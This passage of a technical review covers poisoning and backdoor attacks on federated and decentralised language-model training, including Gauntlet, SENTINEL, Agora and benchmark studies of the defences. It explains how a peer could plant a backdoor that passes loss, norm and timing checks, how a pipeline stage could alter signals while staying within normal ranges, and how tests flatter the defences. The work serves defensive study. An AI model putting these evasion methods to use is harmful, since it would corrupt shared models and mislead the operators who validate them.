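| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

The models differ in their training text and methods, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. The two comparison models are also old. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, likens Covenant-72B to models that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

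### Assigned data make honest peers alike

Equalising norms can distort the average when honest updates differ in size. Lidin and colleagues did not expect this problem because they assumed that every peer trains on an IID part of the same dataset, which should give valid updates similar norms. In simulations where all peers cooperated, equalising the norms did not slow training.

Most defences in federated learning rely on an assumption of this kind about clients but do not ensure that it holds. Gauntlet's operators can make it roughly true, because they choose the dataset and the validator assigns parts of it to peers. The comparison between assigned and random text was meant to stop copying, but it also gives peers a financial reason to use the text they are assigned.

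Assigning the data also helps with the other defences. The validator's test text comes from the same dataset as the peers' training text, so it is representative by design. When honest clients have different data, no aggregation rule can avoid some error. Random assignment nearly removes this error because it gives peers similar data.

Peers can still differ in how much they train. In a simulation, a peer that processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one that processed the standard 400,000. In the live run, the loss at first fell faster than in conventional training, which suggests that some peers did extra work.

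### If peers brought private data

If hospitals used Gauntlet to train a model on their own patient records, the validator could not assign the data or compare results on assigned and random records. It would therefore lose its main protection against copying.

The loss test would also disadvantage the two specialists. If the validator tested updates on ordinary medical text, theirs would probably improve the loss least and rank near the bottom most of the time. With only 15 places available, they could lose all influence on the model. They would earn the least, which would give them a reason to leave or to train on ordinary text instead.

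Privacy would be a further obstacle, because every peer can download the others' updates. This matters little when the training text is public, but if the model were trained on patient records, the updates could expose them. Secure aggregation would hide the updates from other peers, but also from the validator that has to score them.

Lidin and colleagues suggest that future runs could include more heterogeneous participants. Differences in hardware would probably be manageable, but much of Gauntlet depends on participants drawing on the same data.

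### Gaps between the checks

In 2025, Lidin and colleagues named two remaining risks. The scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and a peer may send a harmful update before its score falls. Giving all updates equal norms reduces the second risk but does not remove it. Each round of training the 1.2-billion-parameter model tested five peers and used 15 updates, so at least ten updates entered the model without a loss test in that round. If 30 peers are registered, each has a one in six chance of being tested in any round. A peer could work honestly until it had a high rating and then attack, and the quick checks would not show what its update does.

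The peers also have to trust whoever runs the validator. Bittensor allows several validators, each of which puts up a deposit, but in the 2025 system the one with the largest deposit chose the 15 peers and supplied the official copy of the model.

Gauntlet also depends on trust, because it gives peers a financial reason to follow the rules only as long as they expect to be paid. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that the company accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over it. Covenant AI also alleged that he had suspended the payments to its part of the network, but Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after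 Covenant AI exit* (2026).

### What a loss score can show about backdoors

A fall in loss on ordinary text is good evidence that an update improves the model's general ability. Checking for it helps the validator catch peers that send noise, train on an outdated model or openly try to ruin the model. But any loss test can miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test text. Souly and colleagues note that standard evaluations can also miss backdoors.

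A peer could train on all its assigned text and add a few poisoned documents. Its update would arrive on time, lower the loss, improve the model most on the assigned text and have an ordinary norm, so it could pass every check and earn a payment.

The poison need not take up much of the peer's work. In Covenant-72B, a peer trained on 5,760 sequences of text per round (30 steps of 192 sequences each). If each poisoned document filled one sequence, the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up about 4% of one peer's text in a single round. The number of documents needed might be different in distributed training, but a peer could also repeat the poison in later rounds.

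The success of these runs is weak evidence that the system is secure against such an attacker. If someone had planted a backdoor in Covenant-72B, the model's benchmark results would probably look much the same. The simulations reported for Gauntlet covered a peer that did extra work and one that fell three rounds behind, but no attacker. Lidin and colleagues write that equal norms greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious peers in practice, but they give no figures. The runs do show that the system can cope with unreliable machines and with strangers who want to be paid.

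### Models split across machines

Gauntlet requires every peer to hold the whole model, which excludes most people's computers. In pipeline parallelism, each machine instead holds only a few of the model's layers, called a stage. It sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage and receives gradients back. A malicious machine can corrupt the activations or gradients it sends before anyone has an update to inspect, and the error spreads to honest machines in other stages.

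Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Several machines run copies of each stage on different text, and the verifier keeps a running average of what they send. If $h_{t,r}$ is the signal from machine $r$ at step $t$, the average over $n$ machines is

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} h_{t,r}$$

The verifier measures each new signal's distance from this average in four ways and flags the machine if any distance is far outside the recent range. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one, and removes one violation from its count after 100 clean steps.

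SENTINEL also assumes that the signals from honest machines are statistically consistent with one another. It requires most machines in each stage to be honest, training to begin with a period without attackers, and trusted machines to run the first and last layers.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 600 million parameters and 128 machines, a quarter of the machines in each stage being malicious:

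| Attack | Malicious machines caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Random activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

They conclude that the attacks SENTINEL misses do only limited harm. The harm is limited compared with a loss of 7 or more, but the last attack is not negligible. It raises the loss by 0.17, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability. SENTINEL did catch every machine in an attack that tracked the running average and drifted slowly away from it.

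Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls one middle stage of the model, but neither the data nor the other stages, can plant a backdoor during post-training. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after the finished model had undergone safety training. A verifier that looks for unusual signals would probably miss the altered ones if they stay within the normal range.

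### Deciding who may join

Pluralis Research, which developed SENTINEL, later ran an open training project with a split model. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to help train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the loss stayed only slightly above that of a comparable run on a dedicated cluster.

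Agora screens machines before they join. A service called the Authorizer checks that a machine is fast enough, can be reached by others, runs unmodified software and has an owner with an identity the operators can ban. It then issues a short-lived signed credential, so the operators can exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Other machines verify the credential themselves and reject any machine without one.

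The operators received 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted machines from 208 of them. Nearly nine in ten rejections happened because the run, which had at most about 60 contributors at a time, was full. Fewer than 0.5% were for reasons such as modified or outdated software, an unreachable machine or an invalid access code, so the figures do not measure how well the Authorizer would stop someone trying to deceive it.

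Agora controls the data more tightly than Gauntlet. Separate programs, each assigned part of one public dataset, send text through the model, and contributors process whatever reaches them. The operators also ran the first and last stages themselves and kept four of their own machines in each of the five middle stages.

Contributors still outnumbered the operators' machines in those middle stages by about three to one. The machines in a stage regularly averaged some of their parameters, and the operators' machines calculated the result. A contributor therefore couldn't falsify the average directly, but could still send altered parameters to be included in it. Each machine's weight in the average depended on its own count of examples, so an attacker who got past the software check could overstate that count, as in federated averaging.

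## What realistic tests show about the danger and the defences

Researchers disagree about how dangerous poisoning is for large deployments. Some argue that no attacker could control enough phones to do serious harm, so low-overhead defences are sufficient. Others suspect that defences look strong mainly because their designers tested them under easy conditions. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing attacks that lower overall accuracy with attacks that plant a backdoor, which may succeed even when the share of malicious clients is too small to change accuracy much.

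### The case that large deployments are fairly safe

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attacks assumed up to 25% of clients were malicious, and leading defences up to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. The researchers put the realistic limits at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for attackers who control the client's software.

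The second limit is lower because breaking into phones is expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent access to already hacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. The argument is that anyone with those skills could make money more easily by stealing passwords. This is less convincing if the attacker doesn't want money. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones at that price would cost $2.5 million, which a government could afford.

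In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three datasets with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 or 50 per round. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, 1% malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. In a longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping needs hardly more computation than averaging, so they questioned whether training on phones needs a more elaborate defence.

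Limiting the number of examples per client also worked well against poisoned data. The strongest attacks of this kind gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while honest clients had a few dozen. When malicious clients had at most 100 times as many examples as the average honest client, the attack had almost no effect in tests on handwritten characters and colour photographs, even with plain averaging and 1% of clients malicious. An app can enforce such a limit because an attacker who only poisons data does not control the app.

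Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical among banks and hospitals because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They therefore left it out of their tests for this setting and tried only poisoned data, which had no effect.

### Is plain averaging safe with millions of clients?

Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging reaches high accuracy at realistic shares of malicious clients, but the evidence for this is weaker. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by a number such as $10^{20}$, so a single malicious update ruins the model. The test on handwritten characters had 500 rounds with 50 clients each, or 25,000 updates. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server would receive an average of 2.5 malicious updates per run, and about 92% of runs would include at least one.

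Accuracy still looked good because the researchers recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. The result therefore shows that a server can recover a good model if it keeps earlier versions and notices the collapse, but not that training can continue after an attack. The loss in accuracy is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 10 percentage points in one place and about 2 in another.

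In 2025, Khan and colleagues ran a larger test with text from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each of 342,477 users was a client with their own posts, so the data was naturally divided by user. The server picked 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds to train a language model. The attack by Fang and colleagues clearly lowered accuracy when 20% of users were malicious. When the malicious share was small, the attack had no effect, even on plain averaging. The paper puts the threshold at 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

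Even 2% would mean nearly 7,000 users and an average of one malicious update per round. Under plain averaging, a single update of unlimited size can replace the model, so this attack must have been far weaker than the worst possible one. The server also applied each average with Adam, an optimisation method that scales its steps by the size of recent changes, which limits how far one oversized update can move a parameter. The experiment is good evidence that a common attack fails at this scale, but not that averaging is safe against every attack.

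### Attackers who have to wait their turn

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism of unrealistic tests to backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. Many attack papers put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, whereas a real server picks clients at random. If it picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients in a round must control about 70. At that rate, a single client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked in all of five given rounds.

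An attack may also fail because it is too slow, since the server does not wait for late updates. It may miss the deadline if it has to collect honest clients' updates first or needs long calculations. When Zhang and colleagues timed attacks on a small digit-recognition network, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as normal training.

Chen and colleagues repeated well-known attacks under these constraints, using images, text and tables. The attacks became less stable, and their success depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked consistently strong either lost their effect or noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that drop would help a server detect them. An unstable backdoor can still do harm if the server releases the model while the backdoor works.

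### Backdoors from very few clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they acknowledge in their appendix that attackers can plant one with simple false labels despite leading defences. In a 2018 word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 malicious participants out of 80,000 planted a backdoor. That is 0.01% of participants, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The server in that experiment used plain averaging, though, and clipping can stop some backdoors of this kind.

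DOPA, the single-client attack by Qin and colleagues, planted a backdoor that worked on 70% to 100% of inputs in most tests against 12 defences. This doesn't necessarily contradict the view that small shares are harmless, because one client in 100 is still 100 times the 0.01% limit.

The difference matters because it affects how much weight each update has. Suppose a server picks 1,000 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are malicious. Over 50 rounds it will receive about five malicious updates, as many as in the DOPA tests. But each is a thousandth of its round's updates instead of a tenth, so with clipping it can move the model only a hundredth as far. The DOPA tests are a more realistic warning for a group of ten hospitals than for a large network of phones.

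### How test conditions flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues examined the experiments in 50 papers on defences. About 30% used only MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, on which many attacks do little damage. In the researchers' own tests of the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients, an attack lowered accuracy on digits by at most about 2 percentage points when clients trained for several steps per round. On colour photographs, the drop reached 50 points. A defence tested only on digits may therefore appear effective because the task is easy.

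About half of the papers used IID data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Only 4% reported results for individual clients, so the rest could have missed harm to clients with unusual data. About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or false labels. A defence can stop these and still fail, as FLDetector did, against an attacker who knows how it works.

Simple attacks can also be strong. Zhang and colleagues averaged results on colour photographs over many defences and settings, and found that random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 50.5%, and Min-Max only to 65.7%. A defence designed to catch subtle attacks may miss a crude one, so a test needs to include both kinds.

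Only 24% of the papers tested cross-device training. Tests in which every client joins every round favour defences that rely on clients' past behaviour. These tests also tend to let the attacker control a fifth of all clients, which exaggerates the danger to a network of phones.

About 40% of the papers had clients take a single gradient step per round, which makes defences look worse because training is slow and attackers have more time. In an earlier study with digits, an attack over 2,000 such rounds lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues let clients train longer between exchanges, the model needed only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%.

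### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. They used digits and colour photographs, IID and uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$), and both one gradient step and longer local training per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round, so the results apply more to hospitals than to phones.

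The table shows results for uneven data with longer local training. Accuracy is averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks, and attack success over seven targeted attacks, nearly all of them backdoors. DnC, a defence from 2021, finds the main direction in which updates vary and removes the updates furthest out along it.

| Defence | Digits, accuracy | Digits, attack success | Photographs, accuracy | Photographs, attack success |
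|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 56.5% | 75.7% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.7% | 49.7% | 71.0% | 59.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 47.0% | 54.6% | 71.5% | 8.2% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 29.5% | 87.3% | 44.7% | 55.6% |
| FLTrust | 90.8% | 13.8% | 70.8% | 45.1% |
| DnC | 74.5% | 55.7% | 75.4% | 17.7% |
| FLAME | 70.9% | 40.3% | 68.0% | 20.3% |

No defence did well in all four columns. FLTrust was clearly the best on digits, but its server had reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Even so, targeted attacks on photographs succeeded against it 45% of the time. Multi-Krum was excellent on photographs but preserved accuracy on digits less well than plain averaging. Digits were the harder test for several defences in these tests, so the warning about MNIST does not hold for every set-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence against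 either kind of attack exists for uneven data.

The results for clipping show most clearly why accuracy and backdoors need to be measured separately. On photographs, clipping raised accuracy under model poisoning from 56.8% to 67.6%. But targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often with clipping (58.3%) than without it (55.8%), so the evidence that clipping is enough against untargeted attacks does not apply to backdoors.

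Stopping backdoors can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Krum limited the success rate of targeted attacks on photographs to 10.5%, but accuracy under those attacks was 55.2%, compared with 69.5% for plain averaging. Some rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the 2021 test by Shejwalkar and colleagues on photographs with 1,000 clients, plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%.

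Krum is nevertheless the defence that existing software most often provides. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms. Only three of them offer any defence against poisoning, and all three include Krum.

Defences differ even more in computing time than in accuracy. In the timing test on digits, Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which analyses each model's structure and outputs in detail, took 1.7 million times as long. DnC might be fast enough for ten hospitals but not for thousands of phones per round.

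### What a convincing test would contain

Raj P V and colleagues observe that papers use such different datasets, divisions, attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. A convincing test of a defence would include at least the following:

- **A stated deployment.** A test for phones should pick clients at random from a large population and report how many malicious updates reach the server. A test for hospitals should include one that is malicious in every round.
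- **Naturally divided data.** Stack Overflow posts and handwriting sorted by writer are better than an artificial division. If researchers divide a dataset themselves, they should try several levels of unevenness and vary more than the labels.
- **Crude and adaptive attacks.** At least one attacker should know the defence and plan around it. The attacker should normally see only the data and updates of the clients it controls.
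- **Backdoors with rare triggers.** The triggers should be absent from any data the server uses for checking. Researchers should also measure how often each trigger fools a clean model, because some patterns work without any poisoning.
- **Simple alternatives.** The comparison should include plain averaging, clipping and the defence without an attack. In one test by Khan and colleagues, repairing a poisoned model with FedRecover gave about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication gave about 80%.
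- **Results for everyone, over time.** Ordinary accuracy and backdoor success need separate figures throughout training, not only at the best or final round. Accuracy for each class and client, and the number of honest clients removed, would show who pays for the protection.

Tests with very few attackers also need many repetitions. In the handwriting test with 0.01% malicious clients, about one run in twelve would contain no malicious update, so even a defence that did nothing would appear to work perfectly in those runs.
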